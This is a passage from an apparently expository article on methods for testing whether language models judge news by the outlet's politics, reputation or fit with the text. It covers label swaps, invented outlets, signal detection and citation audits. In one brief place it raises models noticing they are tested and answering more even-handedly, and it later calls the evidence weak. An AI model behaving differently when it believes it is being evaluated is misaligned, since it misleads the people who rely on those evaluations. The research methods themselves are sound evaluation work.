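But a model can prefer left-leaning outlets without favoring the left. If an evaluator puts the same text under the names of all twenty outlets in the running example, the politically blind model accepts it 72% of the time under left-leaning names and 60% under right-leaning ones, because more of the left-leaning outlets are reliable. This reproduces the 12-point raw gap, since using the same text removes differences between articles but not differences in reputation between outlets.

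The same problem affects the AllSides experiment. The right-leaning names in the first experiment included Breitbart, Newsmax and the Epoch Times as well as the Wall Street Journal's opinion pages, and the left-leaning ones included the Associated Press as well as Salon. If the swaps used a similar mix, they changed the apparent reliability of many articles along with their apparent politics. The New York Times, for instance, scores far above Breitbart in Lin and colleagues' combined ratings. Evaluators can reduce this problem by swapping names only between outlets with similar credibility ratings, though any slant in those ratings will then affect the result.

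### Matched items and rotated positions

The AllSides articles also differed in quality, which the experiment didn't measure separately. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with the most careful design so far. It covers shopping, hotel bookings and academic papers, so its results aren't evidence of political bias, but an evaluator could apply the method to news.

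Twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, acted as search agents for 4,822 requests. Each search returned up to ten results, and the agent could select several. A separate model read the text of each result with site names and web addresses removed, then judged which of the user's requirements the result met. The judging model agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

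Song and colleagues then paired results that met exactly the same requirements but came from different sites. To remove the effect of position, they showed a list of ten results in ten runs, moving every result along one place each time so that each occupied every position once. For each position, they compared whether the agent selected the first result of the pair when it appeared there with whether it selected the second when that one did.

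Simple selection rates would still be unfair to a site that mostly competed against popular rivals. Song and colleagues therefore fitted a *Bradley–Terry model*, which estimates the strength of every competitor from a set of paired contests, much as chess ratings do. They used a version that allows ties, since an agent may select both results or neither. If β is a site's rating relative to the average site and ν controls how common ties are, the site's preference score is

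τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν × e^(β/2)).

For example, if e^β is 4 and ν is 5, the score is 3 / 15, or 0.20. The agent selects only this site's result 27% of the time and only the average site's result 7% of the time, a difference of 20 percentage points. The other 67% are ties.

Every model favoured some sites and avoided others in all three domains. Song and colleagues examined the four most common sites in each domain and found a statistically significant preference in 110 of the 144 combinations of model and site. The median score was +15 points for preferred sites and −18 for avoided ones. Models mostly agreed on which sites to prefer. For example, all twelve favoured Walmart, and only two favoured Target.

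These preferences could outweigh quality. Song and colleagues used pairs of results in which one met every requirement the other met, plus one more. They counted an *inversion* when the agent selected only the worse result.

| Source of the worse result | Source of the better result | Median inversion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

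The percentages leave out cases in which the agent selected both results or neither, so 68% is not the share of all searches in which agents made the worse choice. The percentages also don't prove that names caused the inversions. Song and colleagues classified the sites using selections from the same runs, so a site may have been classed as preferred because its descriptions were clearer or more detailed in ways the list of requirements didn't capture.

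Hiding the labels addresses that objection. When Song and colleagues restored the hidden names and addresses, preference scores rose by an average of 5.8 points for preferred sites and fell by 5.9 for avoided ones. In nine of eleven models, the web address alone produced over 80% of the change, so deleting an outlet's name but leaving its address visible does very little to hide the source.

In the label swap, each model chose between two matched items, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site. It saw them with true and swapped labels, in both orders. In every domain, every model chose items more often when they carried the preferred site's name. The advantage ranged from 19.2 to 64.7 points in shopping, from 2.5 to 24.1 for hotels and from 8.8 to 21.4 for academic papers. If a model picks exactly one item each time, an advantage of 64.7 points means it picks the item with the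 preferred name 82% of the time.

In a news version, an evaluator could replace the shopping requirements with checked facts. Two reports would match if they covered the same event and got the same facts right, according to fact-checkers who couldn't see the outlets' names. The inversion test would then measure how often a model picks a report with an error over an accurate one because of who published it.

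### How a useful signal becomes a preference

Song and colleagues also showed how models could acquire such preferences from training that rewards only quality. They trained three small models to pick the better of two products and labelled the products with the names of made-up retailers. When one retailer's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that retailer 70–75% of the time between equally good products. They showed almost no preference when its name appeared on the better product half the time.

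Training on news could have the same effect. If a developer rewards a model for choosing accurate articles, and most of those come from a few outlets, the model may learn to use the outlets' names as a shortcut. This is a response to track record if the model applies it only to individual outlets, but it becomes partisan bias if the model extends it to other, equally reliable outlets on the same side.

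Rebalancing the training examples can weaken an existing preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress 54–63% of the time when the products were equally good. After training on examples in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, the figure fell to 50–52%.

Models also seem to rely on names when a text lacks information they need. When a request specified a price but neither product listed one, five models chose the preferred site's item between 68.8% and 96.4% of the time. Adding the same suitable price to both items reduced these rates by 2.8 to 28.3 points. Telling the models that the web address had nothing to do with price changed the rates by less than 1.5 points. Like the instruction that Khan and colleagues tried, this asked the models to ignore an assumption without replacing it. Telling them that the avoided retailer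 was usually cheap worked better, reducing the rates by 7.4 to 22.5 points, but it gave the models an opposite assumption.

This may help explain why labels hardly changed the ratings given by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 505 people and the three models rated the logic of online comments labelled as written by a human, an AI or a combination of the two. People were much more lenient towards bad reasoning when they thought a human had written it, giving it 3.35 out of 5, compared with 2.40 when there was no label.

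The models could judge the comments' logic from the text alone, so they had little reason to rely on the author. Readers have to take far more on trust when a report is based on an anonymous official. Nahar and colleagues also avoided political topics and used general labels instead of famous names, so the models' stability in this study doesn't show that they would treat news outlets evenly.

### When the name does not fit the text

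The effect of a source name can depend on the text it accompanies. Loi tested this in a preregistered experiment, with the plan made public before the data came in. Five chat models and one specialised evaluator gave 2,976 usable ratings of six short policy arguments, two each on American AI policy, Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing and Swiss nuclear energy. Each rating came from a separate request, so no model could compare the names.

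The clearest result came from GPT-6 Sol, which rated two arguments about AI policy under the names of CODEPINK, an anti-war organisation, and College Republicans, a student group.

| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

A fixed preference for College Republicans would have produced the same difference in both rows. If the civil-rights argument were simply better, both organisations would have scored higher on it by the same amount. Neither explanation, nor the two together, can make the difference between the organisations change with the argument. That change is the *interaction*:

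(0.359 − 0.639) − (0.742 − 0.721) = −0.301.

Sol rarely gives scores above about 0.75, which could reduce the differences between the organisations' scores on the stronger argument. Such a ceiling could shrink a fixed preference but couldn't reverse it. The preference did reverse here, but only by 0.021, so the reversal doesn't fully rule out the ceiling as an explanation.

The result shows how easily the choice of texts can determine the finding. An evaluator who used only the national-security argument would report a large penalty against a left-wing group, while one who used only the civil-rights argument would report almost no difference. The average over both is 0.13 in favour of College Republicans. If there were three civil-rights arguments like this one for every national-security argument, the average would be 0.05. A test of news outlets therefore needs articles that favour each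 side, in proportions chosen before the results are known.

The most natural explanation is that Sol responded to the mismatch between an anti-war group and a national-security argument. Some of the models' written evaluations do include doubts that the source would hold the stated position. But Loi did not vary this fit between source and argument separately from fame, credibility or expertise, so Sol may, for instance, have treated CODEPINK as less knowledgeable about national security. The experiment also had no version without a name, so it can't show whether Sol marked CODEPINK down or College Republicans up. The two organisations differ in much more than their politics, so the result doesn't establish a general rule about left-wing and right-wing sources.

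The effect also varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Sol each had an interaction larger than 0.05 in at least one German and one Swiss comparison, while GPT-4o and the specialised evaluator stayed below that level throughout. Sonnet 4.5 treated two German organisations differently although Loi had placed both on the same side of the borrowing debate, so it did not penalise every departure from a source's political side equally.

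An earlier and much larger experiment found a similar dependence on content. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements. Each model saw every statement without a source and under nine attributions, for 192,000 ratings in total. Without a source, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models, with the largest drop, 6.2 points, in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner.

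DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. But on the war in Gaza, the same attribution raised its agreement by 1.2 points. A general bias against Chinese authors would lower agreement on both topics, so a mismatch between the statement and the views expected of its author is probably part of the explanation.

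Models are sometimes right to consider how well a source fits the topic. When Khan and colleagues labelled papers with the names of academic journals, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but only 19% for computer-vision papers. A medical journal is a better guide to the quality of medical research than of computer-vision research. The equivalent for news would be trusting a financial newspaper more on bond markets than on football, a preference unrelated to the newspaper's politics.

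### Why a swap cannot identify the reason

Changing an article's named source from the New York Times to Breitbart changes at least three things: the source's apparent political side, its reputation for accuracy, and how well the name fits the text. Three models could each accept a liberal article 80% of the time under the first name and 50% under the second, but for different reasons. One might lower its acceptance rate by 30 points for any right-leaning outlet, another for any outlet with a poor accuracy record, and the third for any article that seems out of character for its outlet. The swap gives the same result for all three models, although only the first has a clear partisan bias.

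Testing more texts can help identify the third model. On a conservative article, it would accept 80% under Breitbart's name and 50% under the New York Times', while the other two would still favour the New York Times. The first two are harder to separate because they would produce the same results on every text. The evaluator would need to add the names of other outlets, such as a reliable right-leaning one and an unreliable left-leaning one. Real outlets that fit these descriptions also differ in age, fame and subject matter, which is the main reason to use invented outlets.

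A three-way choice like the one in the AllSides experiment can also help check whether the model reacts to mismatches between articles and source names. When the left-leaning and right-leaning articles swap names, the centrist article keeps its true name. If the model chooses the centrist article more often after the swap, it may be avoiding the mismatched articles. A change in how it divides its remaining choices between left and right would then better indicate the effect of the names themselves.

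### Recognised texts and obvious tests

A model can sometimes identify an article's source even when the label is hidden. It may have read the article in training or recognise the outlet's style, and phrases such as "told the Post" can also reveal the outlet. If the model can identify the sources of many unlabelled articles, its results on them will be closer to its results with true labels, and the evaluator will underestimate how much source names matter.

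Recognition can also distort the results of a swap. A model that recognises a Fox News report under CNN's name may rate it lower because the label appears false, rather than because of how it judges either outlet.

Using newer articles reduces the risk, and Khan and colleagues published their collection software so that others can repeat the test with articles that appeared after a model's training. An evaluator can also ask the model, in a separate conversation, to guess which side published each unlabelled article. If it is right 80% of the time when random guessing would give 50%, the labels aren't well hidden. Repeating the analysis with only the articles the model can't place would help, but those are likely to be the least partisan, so the result may not apply to more strongly slanted reporting.

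Models may also notice that they are being tested and give more even-handed answers. The evidence for this in source tests is weak. In eight of Loi's exploratory runs, the scores were identical under every name, and Loi originally suggested that the models had recognised the test. The October 2026 revision withdraws that explanation because the logs don't show why the scores stayed the same, and scores varied widely in other runs with similar prompts.

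It is still sensible to make the test less obvious by showing only one version of each text per conversation and placing it within an ordinary task, such as choosing stories for a newsletter. The evaluator can then compare the results with those from asking the model directly to rate the same articles. A larger label effect in the newsletter task would be a reason not to rely on the direct ratings, although the difference could also come from asking for choices instead of scores. Asking the model to choose in both tasks would rule out that explanation.

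## Varying political side, track record and truth separately

An evaluator can separate an outlet's politics from its reputation by inventing outlets and choosing what to tell the model about each one. If the model accepts the same claim less often from a conservative outlet than from a liberal one with an identical track record, the difference can't be due to reputation.

### Describing the outlets

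A description might read: "The Calder Herald is a conservative news site. Reviewers checked 100 of its recent stories and found 95 accurate." Switching "conservative" to "liberal" and 95 to 60, separately and together, gives four descriptions in total. This is a *factorial design*, in which every value of one attribute appears with every value of the other. The evaluator shows the model every claim under all four descriptions, in separate conversations, and rotates many invented outlet names across the descriptions so that no name is tied to one side.

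Half of the claims should be true and half false. Within each group, half should favour the left and half the right, because a model may react to a mismatch between an outlet's politics and its message. Real but obscure outlets could replace the invented ones, but they already have track records, and a model trained on text about an outlet may disregard the description in the prompt.

Small differences in wording can outweigh an effect of a few points. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) kept a question and a wrong answer fixed and varied only the description of the answer's source. In all five open-weight models, hedged wording changed the fewest answers and "verified source" changed the most. The "verified source" note overturned 45–88% of initially correct answers in seven of eight models. An evaluator who called the liberal outlet a newspaper and the conservative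 one a site could therefore accidentally create a gap that looks political.

"Conservative" can also mean cautious, which might raise an outlet's rating. Repeating the test with other pairs, such as "left-leaning" and "right-leaning", or with the party whose candidates the outlet endorses, would show whether the result depends on one word. Some descriptions should leave politics out, because a model might mark down any declared partisanship rather than one side in particular. PsyPost's *A newsroom's political makeup affects public trust, study finds* reports experiments in which people responded this way, trusting newsrooms with a clear Democratic or Republican majority less than balanced ones or ones whose politics they didn't know.

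Current models respond to a source's stated track record. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly on their own. They then added a source that endorsed a wrong answer and had supposedly been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The higher the stated accuracy, the more often the models adopted the wrong answer. The prompts called it "an independent source", but tests with news outlets should avoid that phrase because it can mean non-partisan. The stated record should also cover many stories, because a model with little evidence about an outlet may judge it by the average reliability of outlets on its political side, which is statistical discrimination.

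### Checking that the model registered both attributes

A political gap of zero is weak evidence of no bias if the model overlooked the word "conservative". After the judgement, the evaluator can ask the model which way the outlet leans and how many of its stories were accurate. Questions about details the description left out, such as the outlet's age and newsroom size, are also useful.

Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026), in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, asked 1,776 people about an invented researcher who had written a book on abortion. The researcher had either a medical degree and long experience or an engineering degree and less experience, and was pro-life, pro-choice or of unstated views. Participants who agreed with the researcher also thought the researcher's academic background was more relevant and that the researcher had spent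 more years studying. If a model similarly treats a conservative outlet's 95 accurate stories as 85, the two outlets no longer have equal records in its judgement. This is still partisan bias, but it acts through the model's estimate of the outlet's track record.

A correct answer to a question about the description doesn't prove that the model used the description. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models conflicting estimates from four sources, one of which sometimes reported impossible statistics. When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed that source's claim alone, it spotted an impossibly narrow margin of error every time. But when the models saw all four sources together, impossible statistics still increased a source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did, averaged across the models.

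In another experiment, Shapira and colleagues varied who would see the model's answer, and they used a better check. They asked the model who would see it, and they also added a small game in which the most profitable choice depended on the audience. A news version could give the model two outlets with the same politics but different track records and ask it to bet on which one reported a football score correctly. A model that bets on the outlet with the worse record isn't using that information.

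The main results also provide a check, because a model should accept a source's answer more often when the source has a better track record. Models differ greatly in how often they follow any source. When a credible source contradicted the model's first answer, Opus 5 adopted the source's answer 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98% of the time. A model that changes its answer as seldom as Opus 5 would probably show a small political gap even if it favored one side, so an evaluator should report the effect of political side alongside the effect of track record.

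Dropping the judgements that fail a check can remove part of the bias being measured. This would happen if a model failed to recall good track records more often when the outlet was conservative. It is safer to report the results both with and without those judgements. Nahar and colleagues repeated one of their analyses with only the participants who had correctly identified their source label, and found the same pattern.

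### What researchers have tried

The closest experiment on people is *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019). Participants judged whether coloured shapes belonged to a meaningless category and watched four other "participants", which were actually algorithms, do the same. Between shapes, everyone answered political questions. Each algorithm agreed with the participant on either 80% or 20% of those questions and sorted either 80% or 50% of the shapes correctly. Participants then chose whose answers to see, with money at stake.

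| Source | Share of choices | Rated competence at shapes, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar politics, 80% correct | 33% | 75 |
| Similar politics, 50% correct | 30% | 69 |
| Different politics, 80% correct | 24% | 63 |
| Different politics, 50% correct | 13% | 56 |

Political agreement raised the competence ratings by 12 or 13 points, while real competence raised them by 6 or 7. People preferred a like-minded source that was guessing to a skilled one with different politics. But 57 of the 154 participants failed a check on whether they had noticed who shared their politics, and they are not included in the table. Participants did not have to pass a similar check on accuracy, so the remaining group may have paid unusual attention to politics.

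In the abortion experiment, Güngör and colleagues found that the researcher's views affected trust more than twice as strongly as qualifications did.

No published experiment on language models appears to have varied political side, track record and truth independently while leaving the model in its default state. *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea, 2025) came closest. It adapted the shapes experiment for GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, replacing the shapes with sentence patterns. In at least 70% of cases, the models chose a like-minded source that was right half the time over an opponent that was right 80% of the time. But the models were playing people with assigned political preferences, so their choices may show how well they imitate partisans.

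*Whose Facts Win?* supplies much of the method. It tested 13 open-weight models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations, such as two different birth dates for the same person. Because the subjects don't exist, no model could know the answer. The sources, also invented, were government agencies, newspapers with names like "The [place] Herald", social media users and named individuals.

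The measure of preference is

probability of answer A with sources shown − probability of answer A with no sources.

If a model gives A a 50% chance without sources and 62% when a newspaper supports A and a social media user supports B, its measured preference for the newspaper is 12 points. Every pair appeared in both orders.

Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. All of them favoured newspapers with higher circulation. But repetition could reverse this order. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, support moved towards it by an average of 30 points. Naming two users above a single table moved support by only about 6 points. An evaluator should therefore state each outlet's claim once and keep the descriptions the same length.

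In 38 of 195 comparisons, asking the models directly which source was more credible gave the opposite preference to the one their behaviour showed. This is another reason to measure what a model accepts.

*Whose Facts Win?* deliberately left out political leaning. Giving its invented newspapers a leaning and a track record would be a fairly small change and would produce most of the experiment described here. This version still wouldn't test truth, because neither of two invented birth dates is true. Testing truth requires real claims, preferably about events after the model's training.

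### What invented outlets leave out

A model learns about Fox News from a vast number of documents, and two sentences about the Calder Herald are a poor substitute for that knowledge. General rankings can also fail for particular sources. *Whose Facts Win?* cites a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda.

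Stating an outlet's track record probably also shrinks the political effect, since Song and colleagues found that supplying missing information weakens source preferences. A penalty that remains when the record is stated is therefore good evidence of partisan bias, but a model that shows no penalty in this test could still be biased against real conservative outlets whose records it has to infer.

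An evaluator can recover some realism by replacing the labels with a mock website that shows the outlet's endorsements and a log of its corrections, which also makes the purpose of the test less obvious. It also helps to compare the results with a version that swaps the names of real outlets with similar credibility ratings. If conservative outlets lose 4 points in the invented version and 12 in the real one, the extra 8 points could come from fame, age, errors in the ratings or a bias that appears only with familiar names.

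### Splitting the gap

Suppose the experiment gives these acceptance rates:

| | Good record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 80% | 50% |
| Right-leaning | 76% | 42% |

Political side costs a right-leaning outlet 4 points if its record is good and 8 if it is poor. To see how much of a real-world gap this would explain, the evaluator needs to know how common good records are. If 80% of left-leaning and 50% of right-leaning outlets have them, the model accepts:

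- from the left, 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% of claims
- from the right, 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 42% = 59% of claims

The raw gap is 15 points. One way to divide it is to imagine that the model treats right-leaning outlets exactly as it treats left-leaning ones with the same record. Acceptance from the right would rise by

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 points.

The other 9 points come from the difference in records: (0.8 − 0.5) × (80 − 50) = 9.

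Alternatively, if the model treated left-leaning outlets as it treats right-leaning ones, the left-leaning outlets' acceptance rate would fall by 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8 points. The remaining gap of (0.8 − 0.5) × (76 − 42) = 10.2 points would be due to the difference in track records.

Both calculations are correct. They differ because the penalty is larger for outlets with poor records, which are more common on the right. The 6-point figure is the relevant one for a right-leaning publisher's complaint, because it is what those outlets would gain from equal treatment. An evaluator should publish both results, since publishing only one would let them choose whichever of "a third of the gap" and "40%" was more convenient.

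The penalties of 4 and 8 points don't depend on NewsGuard or any other rater, because the evaluator assigned the records, and this is the design's main advantage. Disputes over ratings matter only when the evaluator estimates how common good records are. If 65% of right-leaning outlets really had good records, the same model would produce a raw gap of 9.9 points. By the first method, 5.4 of those points would come from side and 4.5 from records.

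The penalty's doubling from 4 to 8 points overstates the change, because percentages have less room to move near the top of the scale. The difference is much smaller in terms of odds, where a left-leaning outlet's advantage is 1.26 to 1 with a good record and 1.38 to 1 with a poor one.

### How many judgements the test needs

Detecting the difference between 80% and 76% takes more data than one might expect. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgements in each cell of the table is

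(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 0.04² ≈ 1,700.

The 8-point difference needs only about 600 per cell. Showing that the two penalties differ from each other would take about 4,100.

A model can produce 1,700 answers in minutes, so it's tempting to run a few claims many times. But repeated runs mostly measure the same thing again. If a model always rejects a particular claim, running it 100 times reveals no more about other claims than running it once. Suppose an evaluator uses 170 claims and runs each one ten times, and the answers to the same claim have a correlation of 0.8. The 1,700 answers are then worth

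1,700 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 207

independent judgements. With 207 per cell, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect near these rates is about 11 points, so it would usually miss the 4-point penalty. Treating all the answers as independent creates the opposite danger, because it makes the margin of error far too small and chance differences look significant.

Results for different claims may also not be independent. The 7,440 pairs in *Whose Facts Win?* concern only 373 invented subjects, so a model that reacts oddly to one subject may do so in many pairs. An evaluator using a set like this should calculate margins of error by resampling whole subjects. Because a hundred claims from one invented newspaper still test only one name, the evaluator should resample whole outlets too.

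Using the same claims in every cell considerably reduces the number needed. Suppose the model accepts 74% of claims under both descriptions, 6% only when the outlet is described as left-leaning and 2% only when it is described as right-leaning. The acceptance rates are still 80% and 76%, but only the 8% of claims whose verdict changes affect the comparison, so about 380 claims are enough.

### Separating good judgement from a stricter standard

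Acceptance rates alone can't show whether a model is worse at judging one side's claims or just harder to convince of them. Suppose a model accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones from left-leaning outlets, and 70% of true claims and 10% of false ones from right-leaning outlets. If half the claims from each side are true, the model is right 80% of the time on both, so an evaluator who compared only accuracy would miss that it accepts claims from right-leaning outlets less often.

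*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, treats acceptance as a threshold. Each claim gives the model some impression of truth, and the model accepts the claim if the impression is strong enough. Two numbers describe its behaviour:

discrimination = z(true claims accepted) − z(false claims accepted)

threshold = −½ × [z(true claims accepted) + z(false claims accepted)]

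Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.84.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Discrimination | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning outlets | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |
| Right-leaning outlets | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.38 |

The model distinguishes true claims from false ones about equally well whether they come from the left or the right, but it accepts claims from the right only on stronger evidence. Teaching it more facts wouldn't remove this difference in how much evidence it requires.

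Telling a model to be more careful may not help either. Pradhan and Goley gave models a checklist of the exact statistical flaws to look for. On a scale where 1 means the model fully adopts a source's estimate, Claude Sonnet 4.5's reliance fell by 0.45 for sources with impossible statistics and by 0.30 for sources with valid ones, so much of the change was a stricter standard for all sources.

A stricter threshold for one side is not always a mistake. If false acceptances and false rejections are equally harmful, the threshold that produces the fewest errors is

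ln[(1 − p) / p] / discrimination,

where p is the share of claims that are true. When half are true, the best threshold is 0. With a discrimination of 1.8, a threshold of 0.38 is best when p is about 0.33. The model's treatment of the right would therefore be ideal if only a third of right-leaning outlets' claims were true.

The evaluator has to use the same share of true claims for both political sides and both kinds of track record. The model should be told this, because it may otherwise rely on its beliefs about the wider world. One version of the prompt could replace the outlet's record with a statement that half the claims from each outlet in the test are true. If the model still applies a stricter threshold to outlets on the right, a difference in the expected share of true claims can't justify it.

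### Why success rates can mislead

Without an experiment, an evaluator might check how many of the claims a model accepted in ordinary use were true. This is an *outcome test*, which the economist Gary Becker proposed for detecting discrimination. If a bank's minority borrowers repay their loans more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally safe minority applicants. Likewise, if the claims a model accepts from the right are true more often than those it accepts from the left, the model may be applying a stricter standard to claims from the right.

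Varying political side, track record and truth separately is attractive because the evaluator doesn't need to measure everything relevant about each outlet. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) explains that the more common approach, comparing decision rates after adjusting for known differences, generally assumes that the analyst has all the relevant variables.

But the average success rate also depends on how far the accepted claims exceed the standard. Suppose a model accepts every claim that is at least 60% likely to be true, whatever the source. Half the claims it accepts from the left are 65% likely to be true and half are 95% likely, so 80% turn out true. Three-quarters of the claims it accepts from the right are 65% likely to be true and a quarter are 95% likely, so 72.5% turn out true. The outcome test would suggest that the model is more lenient toward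 the right, even though it applies the same standard to both.

Now suppose the model accepts claims from the right only if they are at least 70% likely to be true. If three-quarters of the claims it accepts are 75% likely and a quarter are 95% likely, 80% turn out to be true, the same as on the left. This time the test finds no difference, although the model holds the right to a stricter standard.

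Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*. The weakest claim that the model accepts reveals its standard, but the average also includes all the claims that passed easily. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) makes the same point about hiring, where the average performance of the people an employer hires depends on each group's mix of qualifications as well as on the employer's standard.

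Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading in practice. Their alternative, the *threshold test*, jointly estimates the standard applied to each group and the group's distribution of risk.

Language models allow a more direct test, because an evaluator can ask a model how likely a claim is to be true and, separately, whether it would include the claim in an answer. If the model includes left-leaning claims that it rates at 65% but leaves out right-leaning claims with the same rating, it is applying a different standard to each side. The evaluator also has to check that about 65% of the claims with that rating are true on each side, since the ratings themselves could be biased.

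### Training for truth and political lean

If truth and politics were unrelated in a model, training it to be truthful would not change its politics. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* using *reward models*, which score answers during the training of other models. They trained small reward models of three sizes to prefer true statements, using four datasets of everyday, scientific and encyclopaedic facts. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning opinions, matched by topic.

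The left-leaning opinions scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap was usually wider for larger models. Left-leaning views did especially well on labour unions, climate and energy, while right-leaning views did better on taxes and the death penalty.

Political content in the training facts doesn't explain this, because Fulay and colleagues removed the little they found. They also trained a simple model that could learn only from short runs of words, to check whether true statements and left-leaning opinions shared a style. Style may explain the result for one dataset, which a language model had written, but not for the other three, and they left the cause open.

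The result shows a preference for left-leaning opinions on topics such as unions. Those opinions had no named sources, so the result does not show that a model would reject a true report from a right-leaning outlet. It is still a reason to repeat the full experiment whenever a developer trains a model for accuracy, because the training could make the model better at telling true reports from false ones while also changing its threshold for accepting reports from one side.

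A later study came closer to news by adding party labels to claims with known verdicts. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) used 3,547 statements by American politicians that fact-checkers had judged true or false. GPT-4 and three other early models assessed the statements with and without the speaker's party. The published error rates imply these approximate results for GPT-4, if a false positive is a false statement that the model called true:

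| | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, no label | 46% | 14% | 0.59 |
| Republicans, no label | 38% | 9% | 0.81 |
| Democrats, party shown | 61% | 27% | 0.17 |
| Republicans, party shown | 55% | 17% | 0.41 |

GPT-4 was more likely to accept statements when the speaker's party was named, by about the same amount for both parties. There is no sign that the label "Republican" made it stricter. It was stricter with Republican statements even without the label, perhaps because of their content or because it recognised the speakers. The labels were always accurate, so the study can't show how GPT-4 would judge the same statement if it were attributed to the other party.

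Whether the stricter threshold was unfair depends on the share of true statements, which was 56% for Democrats and 38% for Republicans. By the formula above, those shares would justify a difference in thresholds of about 0.7, which is larger than GPT-4's difference of just over 0.2. But the shares describe only the statements that fact-checkers chose to examine, which may differ from what the two parties usually say.

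### How fact-checkers' choices distort the test

Fact-checkers pick claims that seem important, popular or doubtful, so the claims they check are a very unusual sample. In the PolitiFact data that *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used, 91% of the claims were false or mostly false. A model that called every claim false would be right 91% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini correctly identified 92% of the false claims but only 52% of the true ones.

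Researchers' own filters change the sample further. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) started with 23,495 PolitiFact claims and dropped more than 5,600 that didn't come from public figures, because most of them were false.

Using equal numbers of true and false claims solves only part of the problem, because a true claim that someone thought worth checking may sound less likely than an ordinary true claim. There is some evidence of this in people, as participants in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) initially trusted true headlines that had needed a fact-check slightly less than true headlines from reputable outlets.

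If this selection differs between the sides, it can look like political bias. Suppose a model accepts 90% of true claims that sound plausible and 50% of true claims that sound odd, regardless of politics. In the sample, 25% of the left's true claims sound odd, compared with 75% of the right's, because fact-checkers examined the right's plausible claims less often. The model therefore accepts 80% of true claims from the left and 60% from the right. Political bias doesn't cause this 20-point gap, and collecting more fact-checks of the same kind would only make the gap look more certain.

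False claims can also be unevenly split between left and right. Most of the false items in *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity* leaned right, which the study attributes to the amount of right-leaning disinformation that the fact-checking site Snopes had evaluated. If the few false items that leaned left happened to be easier to spot, a model would seem better at judging left-leaning items.

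For a fairer sample, an evaluator can draw articles at random from both political sides and have people who can't see the outlets' names check every factual claim, including the dull ones. The evaluator can then change one detail in each true claim, such as a date or a vote count, to get false claims of similar difficulty, much as *Whose Facts Win?* did with its invented subjects.

Before adding any outlet descriptions, the evaluator should test the model on all the claims without naming a source. If the model already accepts more of the left's true claims than the right's, the difference comes from the texts, and the evaluator should either match claims on these results or attribute every claim to outlets on both sides. Attributing every claim to both sides is better because the texts are then identical and only the outlet description can change the answer.

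## Auditing the sources that search-connected models cite

In experiments with label swaps and invented outlets, the evaluator chooses what the model reads. A chatbot with web search reads whatever its search returns, so its citations can lean towards one side before the model has judged any outlet. An audit of citations therefore has to identify the step where the lean began.

### From question to citation

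A chatbot usually turns the user's question into one or more search queries. A search engine finds and ranks pages that match them. The model then selects some of those pages and writes an answer with links.

The wording of a query can tilt the results because the two sides use different terms for the same things. A search for "death tax", for instance, will favour pages that use the Republican term for the estate tax. The wording comes partly from the user and partly from the model, which may rewrite the question or split it into several searches. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, reviews earlier audits in which the leaning of search results varied with the leaning of users' queries. The review also covers an audit of Microsoft Copilot before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, in which Copilot relied heavily on British and American sources in English,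 whatever language the question was in.

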